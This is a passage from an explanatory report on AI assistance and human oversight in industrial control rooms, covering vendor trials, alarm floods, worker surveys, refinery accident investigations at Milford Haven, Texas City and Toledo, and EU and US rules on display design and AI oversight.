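TotalEnergies has published slightly more about its trial of a related Honeywell tool at the Port Arthur refinery in Texas. Sudden drops in steam pressure could shut down a compressor. The tool predicted five of these drops, on average 12 minutes ahead, and operators used the time to switch off less important equipment. Control Global's *Honeywell's predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025) adds that the refinery would like 15 to 25 minutes' warning for some predictions. The refinery also tested a prediction about cleaning coke from furnace pipes, which proved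 right, but on only one occasion.

Neither company has reported how many events its system missed. Even if the five pressure drops the tool caught were the only ones that occurred, its long-run detection rate could be as low as 48%.

False alerts matter at least as much. Suppose a system checks the plant every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week, and wrongly predicts trouble in only 0.5% of checks. It will raise about ten false alerts a week. If the plant has one real disturbance a week, operators will soon learn that most alerts are false and may ignore a real one.

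A fair trial would also compare the AI with better ordinary alarms. At the reactor, an alarm on the water valve's opening would also give early warning, without machine learning. The case for AI prediction is stronger where no single reading reveals the problem.

### More equipment for each operator, and less experience

Honeywell says it aims to widen each operator's responsibilities and, as older staff retire, to let less experienced operators run plants with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. Oil & Gas Journal's *TotalEnergies Port Arthur complex expands use of AI-assisted technology* (2025) describes a similar aim in Texas, where the tool is meant to give early-career engineers the insight of veterans.

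The first aim can make a failure of the AI much more serious. Suppose one unit of a plant needs five three-minute interventions an hour, or 15 minutes of work, which fits Müller and Oehm's figures for process plants. If the AI takes over four of the five, the operator spends only three minutes an hour on the unit. A manager could then give one operator four units and still leave them less work than before. But if the AI stops, the four units need 60 minutes of work an hour, even if nothing else is wrong. Hams says that manual interventions can rise from a few an hour to hundreds in an abnormal situation, so the operator could not keep up.

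Giving each operator more units saves on wages but probably makes operators more likely to mishandle a failure. A plant should decide how many units to give each operator by testing what happens with the AI switched off, for instance on a simulator.

The second aim is a reasonable response to retirements, but the system gives operators the veteran's answers and may not teach them the reasons behind those answers. In the formaldehyde experiment, participants with AI advice also understood the faults less well. Honeywell's approach is to have software handle abnormal situations, which are the ones operators learn most from.

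The system's safety depends on process experts who check every response, and today's experts learned what they know by dealing with disturbances. If the next generation rarely handles disturbances, the plant may eventually have nobody who can tell a good response from a bad one.

Some of the tools could help operators learn. One at Port Arthur shows them earlier occurrences of an alarm and what worked then, much like the record of past faults that Müller recommends. A trainee could propose a response before seeing the recorded one. Plants would need to give staff time for this, since a tool bought to save labour does not automatically leave time for training.

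### What the companies have measured

The four trials differ in who acts and in how much the companies have measured.

| Site | Who acts | Reported results | Projections and aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials, Yokkaichi | AI moves two valves | No takeover in 35 days; 40% less steam for holding the level | Hold the level within about 2% of its target instead of 5% |
| Evonik Oxeno, Marl and Antwerp | Operator, on the software's advice | About 6% less steam per unit of product | Savings of 9% to 18% |
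| Borouge, Ruwais | AI recommends and makes some decisions | No figures for the site | Up to 20% more efficient, 20% less downtime, up to 15% lower operating costs |
| TotalEnergies, Port Arthur | Operator, after a prediction | Five pressure drops predicted, 12 minutes ahead on average | Warnings 15 to 25 minutes ahead |

ENEOS provides the strongest evidence that AI can run part of a plant for years. Sakura says the company did not want to replace control loops that already worked, so it picked a frequent, repetitive task with a clear goal. This success is little evidence that AI can also take over handling rare disturbances, as Honeywell proposes.

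None of the four companies has published results from a comparison group, such as a similar unit that ran without the AI over the same period. Before-and-after figures also include the effects of new maintenance, extra attention from engineers and changes in demand. Companies are more likely to announce a trial that went well than one they abandoned.

Records of AI failures would be even more useful. A plant could publish how often its AI gave wrong advice or had to be stopped, why, and how long operators took to notice and recover. ENEOS may already have some of this information from the six months in which its AI only gave recommendations. At one every 15 minutes, operators would have judged about 17,500 recommendations. If the plant recorded which ones they rejected and which turned out to be wrong, it could use far more cases than any laboratory experiment provides to estimate how well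 operators check an AI.

The companies also report only process measures, such as steam use and product quality. These measure how well the operator and the AI perform together while the AI is working, not how well the operator would do alone.

### What European workers report

Company accounts also seldom include what workers dislike. The staff quoted in Yokogawa's case study spoke for their employer in a supplier's publication, although the case study still included the nervous phone calls. The car workers who tested projected instructions were much blunter, telling a university researcher that the system got in their way.

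Large surveys avoid this problem because they are not tied to a particular product. Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* is based on more than 36,600 face-to-face interviews in 35 countries, and covers skills and discretion as well as pay and prospects. The European Commission and its Joint Research Centre (JRC) surveyed more than 70,000 EU workers, focusing on digital tools and monitoring; Digital Watch summarises the survey in *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*. *OSH Pulse 2025*, by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, surveyed more than 28,000 workers about technology, stress and health.

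| Topic | Share of workers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| A computer program monitors their performance | 17% | Eurofound |
| A computer program allocates their tasks | 16% | Eurofound |
| A computer program determines when they work | 10% | Eurofound |
| Employer digitally tracks their working hours | 37% | JRC |
| Severe time pressure or work overload | 44% | EU-OSHA |

Eurofound's first three figures come from *A new world of work* and count people who said this happened to a large extent or to some extent. The figure on time pressure appears in HSE Review's *One in three EU workers exposed to climate risks*.

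The share of workers under digital monitoring is 17% or 37%, depending on the question. These figures do not contradict each other, because a system that records when people arrive is much less intrusive than one that rates their work. The surveys also differ on AI use. In Eurofound's *Europe’s workers value safety, trust and well-being*, 12% of workers use generative AI in their jobs, while nearly a third in the JRC survey use AI chatbots. Different wording and later interviews may contribute to the gap.

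The JRC survey links digital monitoring and algorithmic management, in which software directs or evaluates workers, to more stress and less autonomy. Eurofound also finds that technology creates more tasks than it removes, which fits Dekker and Woods's view that automation changes the work itself. But these results cover all kinds of jobs, and Eurofound finds algorithmic management especially common in financial services, where the work has little in common with running a refinery.

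Even a very large survey includes few control-room operators. If one worker in 200 had such a job, Eurofound's sample would contain about 180 of them, or roughly five per country. A result for all 180 would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and five respondents would be too few to draw conclusions about a single country.

### Separating the tool from the job

A survey can show that workers with a certain tool are under more pressure, but not that the tool causes it. Suppose a survey covers 1,000 packaging workers and 1,000 control-room operators. Software monitors 80% of the packaging workers and 20% of the operators. Time pressure affects 60% of packaging workers and 30% of operators, whether or not they are monitored. The survey would then find time pressure among 54% of monitored workers and 36% of unmonitored workers, even though monitoring has no effect on it in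 this example.

| | Monitored | Not monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging workers under time pressure | 480 of 800 | 120 of 200 |
| Operators under time pressure | 60 of 200 | 240 of 800 |
| Both groups together | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 360 of 1,000 (36%) |

In this example, monitored workers are 18 percentage points more likely to be under time pressure, even though monitoring has no effect. The difference arises because most of them are packaging workers, whose job is more hectic.

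Researchers can correct for this by comparing people in the same occupation, but their plants may still differ. A short-staffed plant may buy an AI assistant because its operators are overloaded, and in a survey the assistant would then appear to cause the overload. Surveys can also overstate operators' satisfaction with a new system if those who most dislike it leave before the survey takes place.

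Workers know whether they feel rushed or watched, but they may not notice that they understand the plant less well, as in the formaldehyde experiment. A survey could therefore miss a loss of skill or situation awareness even if every answer was honest.

Plants that are expanding their use of AI could produce better evidence at little extra cost. If Borouge extends the system at Ruwais, it could draw lots to decide which units get it first and use the waiting units as the comparison group. Before the system arrives and again a year later, the company could ask operators in both groups about pace and autonomy, and test them on the same simulated fault without the AI.

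## Accident investigations

Companies seldom publish what happens when their operators lose control of a plant, but after a serious accident, official investigators can obtain the alarm log, the recorded readings and the operators' accounts. Three refinery investigations are especially useful to compare because the accidents began in much the same way. In each, liquid kept flowing into a vessel that could not empty fast enough, and the control room operators did not see where it was going.

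### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm upset several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Operators shut most of them down but kept one running. The outlet valve on a vessel in that unit had stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into the vessel and escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare, which burns off waste gas and could not handle so much liquid. About five hours after the storm, a pipe broke and roughly 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

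The operators could have discovered the blockage by comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out. But the control-room graphics lacked the necessary overview of the process, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. The regulator adds that too many alarms made the operators' response less effective, and that they should have shut the unit down instead of trying to keep it going. That last criticism is fair, but an operator who sees an open valve on the screen has some reason to expect the vessel to drain.

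The investigators recommended that British refineries set up their displays to show how much liquid enters and leaves a unit. This is a material balance, the kind of relation that ecological interface design displays.

### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a unit after maintenance and pumped liquid into a tall distillation tower while the valve at its base was closed. Crews often filled the bottom of the tower above the range of the level gauge during a start-up, although no written procedure covered this.

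The gauge measured the level from the buoyancy of a submerged cylinder. Once liquid fully covered the cylinder, the reading depended only on the liquid's density, and the gauge was calibrated for the wrong density. As the liquid warmed up it became lighter, so the reading fell while the tower filled. Shortly before the explosion, the gauge showed about 2.4 metres of liquid, while the tower held about 48. The liquid then overflowed into a drum that vented to the open air, and the vapour ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

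A high-level alarm on the tower had been active throughout the start-up, so it could not signal that the level was still rising. The alarm on the overflowing drum never sounded. The screens did not show the flow into the tower next to the flow out, a comparison that would have exposed the false level reading.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), also examines staffing and fatigue. One control-room operator was running three units, although an earlier assessment had recommended a second operator for start-ups. Operators had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row. Investigators can establish how long people worked, but not how much a rested operator would have noticed on the same screens. The false reading would have misled a rested operator too, though a second operator might have had time to question it.

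### Toledo, 2022

The third accident, at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, began after crews replaced the gauge that measured the water at the bottom of a drum of naphtha, a flammable liquid similar to petrol. Water would spill into the naphtha line at a reading of 100% on the old gauge but at 69% on the new one, and nobody had told the operators. Late on 19 September 2022, the reading levelled off at 69%, which looked safe even though water was spilling into the line.

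According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), the water upset equipment downstream, a relief valve began to shake violently, and the next morning a small pipe broke off. Operators shut down the unit that treated naphtha and bypassed a gas plant that used it. From then on, the naphtha could go only to a storage tank.

The main crude oil tower was unstable all day, and its high-pressure alarm stayed on for about eight hours. In the afternoon, managers and engineers discussed shutting the tower down and decided against it. One of them summarised the meeting in an email but never sent it. The night shift's refinery coordinator later told investigators that he "had no technical guidance on how to operate it".

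Shortly before 5 p.m., a night-shift operator cut off the light crude oil, which made up about a third of the feed, to reduce the amount of naphtha. A pump automatically sped up and replaced it with heavy crude. This abrupt change upset the tower, and the level in the naphtha drum rose from 65% to 89% in less than two minutes. An overflow could have tripped a compressor and shut down another unit. At 5:41 p.m., the operators opened a valve to store the excess in the bypassed gas plant.

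They did not know that the day shift had closed the outlet at the bottom of the gas plant's tower. The bypass had also left an open path from that tower to the drum that supplies fuel gas to the refinery's furnaces. The tower filled in about 14 minutes, and at 6:09 p.m. naphtha began to overflow into the fuel gas drum.

### Draining the wrong liquid

An alarm on the fuel gas drum sounded at 6:10 p.m. About six minutes later, a control-room operator asked the outside operators to check the level, then told them to drain the drum as fast as they could. The outside operators believed the liquid in it was a water-based solution, as it usually was.

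One of the drum's two level gauges inferred the level from the weight of the liquid and was calibrated for the solution the drum usually held. Naphtha weighs about 72% as much, so naphtha covering the gauge's whole range should read about 72%. The reading stuck at 67%, too low to reach that gauge's upper alarm. The other gauge measured the surface by radar and still read correctly. The difference between the two readings was a sign that the liquid was not the usual one, but operators had no instructions to compare them.

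The gauge became even more misleading when the outside operators opened a small drain beside it. The reading dropped to zero, as if the drum were emptying, while about 18,700 barrels a day were flowing in and the closed drain to the flare could remove only about 9,800.

Two of the outside operators, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, then released liquid onto the ground. A nearby gas detector reached its danger level at 6:39 p.m. and set off a local horn, but a configuration error had disabled its alarm in the control room. The vapour ignited at 6:46 p.m., and both brothers died of their burns. A control-room operator realised where the naphtha was coming from and closed the valve only at 7:04 p.m.

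### Seconds per alarm

Between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m., the operators' console recorded 3,712 alarms, about one every 12 seconds. One person normally ran this console, but two did so that night. If they had divided the alarms perfectly, each would have had this much time per alarm:

| Period before the fire | Alarms | Time between alarms | Time per alarm for each operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5:30 to 6:45 p.m. | 765 | 5.9 s | 12 s |
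| 6:10 to 6:17 p.m. | 55 | about 9 s | about 18 s |
| Busiest ten minutes of the night shift | 281 | 2.1 s | 4.3 s |

An operator can read a message in eighteen seconds but cannot trace a liquid through three vessels in that time. The most frequent alarm, which sounded 22 times in one minute, was for high flow from the gas plant to the fuel gas drum, the path the naphtha was taking. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it.

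The alarm flood probably explains why the operators missed this clue, and it may have delayed their response to the fuel gas drum. It explains less about the earlier decisions, because even with fewer alarms the operators would not have known about the closed outlet, the open bypass or the unsent email. Calling the outside operators earlier would not have been enough either, because the naphtha kept flowing until someone closed the valve.

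### What deserves an alarm

Alarm management means choosing alarms and controlling when they sound. The main guides are the American standard ISA-18.2, its international counterpart IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, which comes from an association of industrial equipment users. Their starting point is that an alarm should require a timely response from the operator.

By this test, the system should raise an alarm when the reactor's water valve opens unusually wide, but a reminder that the strainer is due for cleaning next week belongs on a maintenance list. If the operator would only pass a message on to someone else, the system should send it to that person directly.

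Designers set alarm priorities according to how serious the consequences are and how soon the operator must act. A common target is to give about 5% of alarms the highest priority, 15% a medium one and 80% a low one. Priorities help only while the total number of alarms is manageable. At this ratio, the 281 alarms in Toledo's busiest ten minutes would have included about 14 of the highest priority. The alarm on the fuel gas drum had high priority and its own colour, but went unanswered for six minutes.

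Several methods reduce the number of alarms:

- A deadband stops an alarm from repeating when a reading hovers around its limit. An alarm that sounds at 85 °C might clear only below 83 °C.
- A delay ignores readings that cross the limit for only a moment.
- Shelving lets an operator silence a known alarm for a limited time.
- State-based suppression changes or silences alarms according to what the equipment is doing. A low-flow alarm on a pump is useless when the pump is meant to be off.

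Alarm shelving and state-based suppression can also hide a real problem. At Toledo, an operator shelved two high-level alarms on the gas plant's tower while deliberately filling it. This was understandable because the operator already knew the level was rising, but it removed the warning that the tower was nearly full. State-based suppression could have had the same effect if it had treated the gas plant as out of service. Operators called the plant bypassed, but gas was still flowing through it and it could still fill with naphtha. A suppression rule should therefore depend on measured flows and valve positions, not just on the plant's nominal state.

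The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concludes that deadbands and delays would have made the alarm flood more manageable, and that operators could then have stopped the naphtha. The alarm counts support the first claim better than the second. The six most frequent alarms made up 47% of the 765 in the last 75 minutes. Without those six, operators would still have received about 54 alarms every ten minutes. The 765 alarms came from 203 different measurements or devices, so even if each had sounded only once, there would have been about 27 every ten minutes. To get below that, the refinery would have needed to suppress alarms effectively according to plant state, or to shut down earlier.

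### Benchmark rates

The guides judge alarm systems by how many alarms one operator receives.

| Situation | Alarms per operator in ten minutes | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | About 1 | Acceptable |
| Normal running | About 2 | Most that is manageable |
| Any time | More than 10 | Alarm flood |
| After a major upset | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with (EEMUA 191) |
| After a major upset | More than 100 | Excessive; operators are likely to stop using the system (EEMUA 191) |

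ISA-18.2 recommends that an alarm system spend less than about 1% of the time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. Since 1% of a 30-day month is 7.2 hours, a plant could meet the target with one seven-hour flood every month, all of it on a single operator's shift.

Toledo's record shows that monthly averages reveal little about individual alarm floods. In January and February 2022, the console was in flood 0.2% to 0.3% of the time, well within the target. The 12 hours before the fire would have accounted for only about 1.6% of a month, so a manager looking only at the monthly figure would have seen a modest overrun. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board therefore wants the standard to set targets for individual floods, including their length and peak rate.

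The limit of ten is a rule of thumb, since the time an alarm takes depends on the response it requires. An operator can quickly acknowledge ten related alarms from one stopped pump, but an unexplained level in a fuel gas drum may need full attention for ten minutes. Warnings that AI tools give ahead of alarms should count towards the same limit, because each one takes time to read.

### What changed at Toledo

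The refinery's new owner, Ohio Refining Company, has since adopted the EEMUA guidance for upsets. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, it now measures alarm floods daily as well as monthly, and reviews every console that exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes. The board has closed its recommendation on this point.

These steps have changed how the refinery manages its alarms, but they do not yet show that operators receive fewer alarms during an upset. The baseline is about 5 to 8 alarms an hour in the first three months of 2022 and 255 an hour on the day of the fire. A fair test would compare similar upsets, because a month with few alarms after the changes may be one in which nothing went wrong.

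Other changes reduce the need for operators to work everything out in time. The valve to the gas plant now opens only far enough to pass about 10,000 barrels a day, instead of up to 30,000. The fuel gas drum drains automatically, and an alarm sounds if its two level gauges disagree by more than ten percentage points. A new procedure specifies when excessive pressure requires operators to shut the crude tower down or stop its feed. Under that rule, they would have done so before noon on the day of the fire.

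### Missing help and misleading help

The three accidents had less to do with how much the machines did than with what they failed to do or showed wrongly.

| Accident | Help that was missing | Help that was badly designed or maintained |
|---|---|---|
| Milford Haven | Overview of flows in and out | Shut valve shown as open; too many alarms |
| Texas City | Material balance; automatic stop on high level; second operator | Level reading that fell as the tower filled; alarm that stayed on |
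| Toledo | Material balance; automatic stop on high level; instructions for draining the drum | Gauge with a new scale; gauge set for another liquid; repeated alarms; disabled gas alarm |

Operators had no material balance display in any of the three accidents, although the last happened 28 years after the first. At Toledo, the display could have shown 13 barrels a minute entering the gas plant's tower and none leaving at the bottom. It would have needed no AI and very little calculation, but it depends on flow meters that work outside normal conditions. One of Toledo's flow meters was off its scale for much of the afternoon of the accident.

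An automatic stop would have helped even more. Designers of the gas plant had considered one that would close the naphtha valve when the tower was too full, but reviewers judged it unnecessary because the tower had a pressure relief valve. The relief valve protected the tower from bursting but did not keep naphtha out of the bypass. With an automatic stop, the refinery might have lost a compressor and a unit's production, but the tower would not have overflowed. ExxonMobil had similar gaps. After Texas City, it checked about 500 of its vessels and found that 30% needed more protection against overfilling.

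None of the three accidents is a clear case of too much automation. Toledo comes closest, because the pump that made up for the missing light crude kept the total flow steady while the composition changed abruptly. Toledo also lends some support to Bainbridge's concern about practice. The operator regularly assigned to the console that night had worked it alone for less than a month. The refinery had no simulator for the crude tower, so operators learned to handle its upsets during real ones. But their problem was inexperience with rare events, not skill lost to automation, and less automation would not have solved it.

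The entries in the table also should not all be counted as "more assistance". The control room with 281 alarms in ten minutes already had plenty of assistance in the broad sense, but it needed fewer messages, one better picture of the process and an automatic stop.

### Hindsight and the upsets nobody reports

Investigators know the outcome of an accident, so they can pick out the one alarm that mattered from thousands that did not. The Toledo operators had to find that alarm without knowing there was one to find. One of them told investigators that the disturbance had seemed like a "normal upset". The safeguards were still missing, but this difference in knowledge is a reason to distrust claims that operators would have acted correctly if they had received fewer alarms.

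The cause that investigators name also depends on who they are and how far back they look. BP's own investigators called staff's failure to follow procedures a critical factor in the Texas City disaster, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). The U.S. Chemical Safety Board attributed the same disaster to deficiencies at all levels of the company. For Toledo, however, the board named the operators' opening of valves and a flange as the cause, and listed the missing safeguards, the alarms and management's failings as contributing factors. The sequence of events in such reports is usually more reliable than the ranking of causes.

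An earlier upset at Toledo allows a rare comparison with the fatal accident in 2022. In November 2019, after the refinery lost steam pressure, an operator opened the same valve for the same reason. Naphtha flowed through the same bypass into the same drum, and the two level gauges disagreed in the same way. That time, the operators reduced the flow before naphtha reached the furnaces. Nobody was hurt, and the improvisation was considered a success.

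BP investigated the 2019 upset, but its follow-up dealt only with a blockage elsewhere in the gas plant. The public knows about the case because of the later fire. Most upsets that operators resolve never become public, and many are not even investigated internally. At Texas City, the system that vented the liquid had been involved in eight serious incidents in the ten years before the explosion, and BP had investigated three of them.

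Accident reports are written only after something goes wrong, so they can't be used to calculate how dangerous an alarm flood is. The console at the Toledo refinery was in flood for about 98 hours in July 2022 and 29 hours in August, mostly while units were starting up, without a fatal fire. Those floods may have been milder, or the operators may have handled them well, in which case an investigator who studied only the fatal fire of 20 September would not learn how.

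Plants could gather some evidence about which alarms and displays help operators during an alarm flood, because their control systems log every alarm whether or not an accident follows. A refinery could pick ten alarm floods that ended safely, replay the displays with the operators who were on shift, and ask what they looked at, what they ignored and which reading they used to identify the problem.

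## Design rules in standards and law

Accident investigators can recommend better displays and alarms, but most plants have to adopt them only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. Standards are voluntary agreements among experts, but in the EU a manufacturer who follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that supports a particular law, can presume that the product meets that law's requirements.

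### Workload, control centres and displays

ISO 10075, the international standard on mental workload, is meant to prevent "over- as well as underload", according to OSHwiki, the online encyclopedia of the EU's workplace safety agency. OSHwiki describes the 2000 edition of Part 2, which covers four harmful effects: fatigue, monotony, reduced vigilance, and mental satiation, the aversion people develop to repeating the same task. Designers can reduce fatigue by leaving irrelevant readings off the screen, and they can reduce monotony by varying the tasks and letting people set their own pace.

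Toledo's 281 alarms in ten minutes show why operators should not be overloaded. The evidence against underload comes from vigilance experiments. According to OSHwiki, performance can drop after as little as 10 to 20 minutes, which is earlier than Bainbridge's half hour. But the standard gives no figure for the right load, and an average can mislead, because an operator who is idle for 55 minutes and overwhelmed for five has a moderate average workload.

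A related European standard, EN 614-2, guides machine designers in dividing functions between operator and machine. The machine takes the simple, repetitive tasks, and the operator keeps complete tasks that include planning, carrying out and checking the work. This improves on Fitts's list because the designer has to consider the job left to the operator.

ISO 11064 covers control centres in seven parts, on topics including room layout, lighting and evaluation. Part 1, from 2000, requires designers to analyse the operators' tasks before they lay out the room, to involve future users, and to test and revise the design. At the reactor, a task analysis would show that the operator needs to see the valve opening and the water flow side by side. The requirements are sensible but rest on expert consensus. Nobody seems to have compared control rooms that followed the standard with similar ones that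 did not.

The American standard for operator displays is ISA-101.01, which the International Society of Automation released in 2015. The international standard is IEC 63303, *Human machine interfaces for process automation systems* (2024). Both cover the whole life of a display system, including maintenance. Under ISA-101.01, a plant writes down its display principles and arranges its screens in levels, from an overview of a whole area down to single devices.

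An overview screen is the obvious place for the material balance that operators lacked in all three refinery accidents, but the plant still has to decide to include it. The rules on maintenance matter as much. Toledo's new level gauge had a different danger point from the old one, and a plant that reviews its displays after every equipment change is more likely to catch such a difference. The accidents and the experiments with ecological displays support parts of these standards, but none of them tested the standards themselves.

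### Nuclear guidance in the United States

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two guides for the staff who review control room designs. NUREG-0700 (revision 3, 2020) contains detailed guidelines for displays, alarms and controls. NUREG-0711 (revision 3, 2012) covers the design process in 12 elements, including experience from earlier plants, allocation of functions, staffing, training, and monitoring of performance once the plant is running. Neither guide is law, and an applicant can propose another way of meeting the regulations.

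The most useful element is integrated system validation, in which crews work through realistic scenarios on a simulator with the finished displays, procedures and automation. This tests operator and machine as one system, as Hollnagel and Woods wanted, and can reveal problems that checking individual screens would miss. Like the Halden experiments, however, it involves few crews. If six crews all handle a scenario successfully, the true failure rate among crews could still be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level.

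### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It binds manufacturers, including firms that build machines for their own use. They must reduce the operator's fatigue and psychological stress to the minimum possible, and take into account at least a list of ergonomic principles. Four of these bear on assistance:

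- avoiding a work rate set by the machine
- avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration
- adapting the interface to the foreseeable characteristics of the operators
- where relevant, having a self-evolving machine communicate what it is going to do and why

"Self-evolving" machines are designed to change their behaviour or logic, for instance through learning, and can act with some autonomy. They must stay within a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. If software performs a safety function, the machine must record data on its safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. Neither learning nor an operator may change a setting in a way that could create a hazard.

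The evidence behind the four principles varies. Vigilance research supports the principle on monitoring. Evidence from car workers who had to wait for a camera to approve each step supports the principle on work rate, but it comes from only two teams. The duty to communicate planned actions has mixed support. At Halden, transparency helped crews follow small devices, but not an agent that carried out whole procedures. A self-evolving machine that announces its plans is more like that agent than like the small devices.

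The Regulation also leaves gaps. It defines machinery as an assembly with a drive and at least one moving part, so it probably covers the reactor's stirrer but not a program that gives advice on a control-room screen, unless the supplier sells that program as part of a machine or as a safety component. The Regulation excludes machines for nuclear installations if complying with it might undermine nuclear safety. A software update counts as a "substantial modification" only if, among other conditions, the manufacturer had not planned it. Monthly updates planned from the start would therefore not count, even if each one changed which errors operators have to look out for.

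### Which industrial AI counts as high-risk

The main duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 concern "high-risk" systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties and changed which industrial systems they cover.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Duty to support staff's understanding of AI, which the Omnibus has since softened |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin |
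| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for AI uses on the Act's own list |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products; latest date for the new AI rules for machines |

An AI system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. It may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. Or its use may be listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity but does not mention refineries, chemical plants or packaging lines. Annex III also includes employment, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes, and this covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. An AI that rates assembly-line workers is therefore more clearly high-risk than one that advises a refinery.

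In future, the requirements for high-risk AI in machines will appear only in the Machinery Regulation. This change "long remained contentious", according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation. The Commission has to add requirements that reflect those of the AI Act, including human oversight. But the Omnibus does not require the Commission to carry over the Act's duty on employers to assign that oversight to competent, trained people with the authority to act. For machines, the overseers' competence, training and authority will depend on general workplace safety law.

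The Omnibus also redefined "safety component" to exclude AI that only assists users or optimises performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Evonik's steam-saving advice would probably fall outside the definition. The reactor's strainer adviser would probably not be high-risk either, because chemical production is not on the list, but it could be if it were a safety component of a pressure vessel that needs an outside assessment.

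In electricity supply, the boundary between high-risk and other tools is hard to follow. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, classifies anomaly detection as high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions such as grid stability or shutdown. It excludes a tool that warns the control centre of an impending outage, partly because a false warning does not itself cause an outage. It also excludes a tool that detects anomalies for a human operator to check.

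This reasoning assumes that operators check the advice. Many of the Berlin students did not, or checked and still missed the error. A grid operator who relies on outage warnings may also stop looking for problems the tool has missed. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the classification a "narrow gateway", and the draft examples make it narrowest for systems that only advise.

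A supplier that puts a type of high-risk system on the market before the duties start can also keep selling that type without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### Oversight and automation bias in Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations. The Omnibus left this article unchanged.

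Article 14 names a finding from experimental psychology, which is unusual for a law, and the finding is sound. But awareness is a weak remedy. In the Berlin experiments, experiencing a wrong diagnosis in training worked better than a warning. To meet the purpose of the article, a provider should supply realistic wrong outputs for training as well as a paragraph in the manual.

The article is aimed particularly at systems that make recommendations, but many industrial advisory systems fall outside the high-risk category. For these, the employer's main remaining duty is to support staff's understanding of AI. Since the Omnibus, employers no longer have to ensure that this understanding reaches a sufficient level.

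### Guidance for AI in operational technology

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies, together representing seven countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary, but it fits control rooms better than the AI Act because it applies whether or not the law classes a system as high-risk.

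The agencies advise plants to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They also advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, and test the AI away from the running plant first. They recommend that staff learn to check the AI's output against other sensors and their own senses, and keep the skills they need when the AI fails.

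Most of this agrees with the evidence. The formaldehyde experiment supports trying simpler help first, since sorted alarms made more difference in the alarm flood than the AI did. ENEOS kept its ordinary alarms and interlocks and ran its AI as an adviser for six months. But its later record shows that AI can hold a liquid level for years without anyone approving each move, so the advice on active control should not require operators to confirm every valve movement.

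CISA and its partners also expect human oversight to help detect errors, but they offer no experiment to support this. The Siemens experiment shows that whether oversight helps depends on the design, since workers without a heatmap did worse than the AI alone.

The guidance includes a worked example in which AI predicts a generator's failures 30 days ahead. The measures of success are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and 10% better equipment effectiveness. None of these measures shows whether maintenance staff can recognise a wrong prediction.

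### Where the rules conflict

A duty to oversee an action makes little sense if the action is over before a person can judge it. OSHwiki, citing the standard EN 894-1, gives at least half a second for a conscious reaction to an unexpected signal. That is enough to press a button, but not to work out whether a diagnosis is right. The Berlin students needed about 21 seconds to send the right repair order even with the fastest aid. There are several possible answers:

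- People can oversee the action in advance, by approving its limits and testing it on past and simulated faults. The fixed valve limits at ENEOS work this way.
- The plant can give the task to a simple shutdown system instead of AI. Engineers can then check the rule before it is ever needed.
- The software can wait before it acts, if the process allows. Operators with time to look may check more, as the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues suggests.
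- People can review the action afterwards from a log. This protects the next batch, not the present one.

Article 14 allows these solutions because it requires oversight to match the system's risk, autonomy and context. For fast actions, the first two are the best choice, because a confirmation button provides no real oversight if nobody has time to use it.

Overseeing a slow system creates the opposite problem. Article 14 calls for someone to monitor it, while the Machinery Regulation directs manufacturers to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. A plant can satisfy both by having software detect departures from agreed limits and alert the operator. Since that software can fail, the operator should also make a short check at set times, such as an hourly comparison of the heat removed with how far the valve is open. This check is an active task with a result to record, though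 Bainbridge's warning about written logs still applies.

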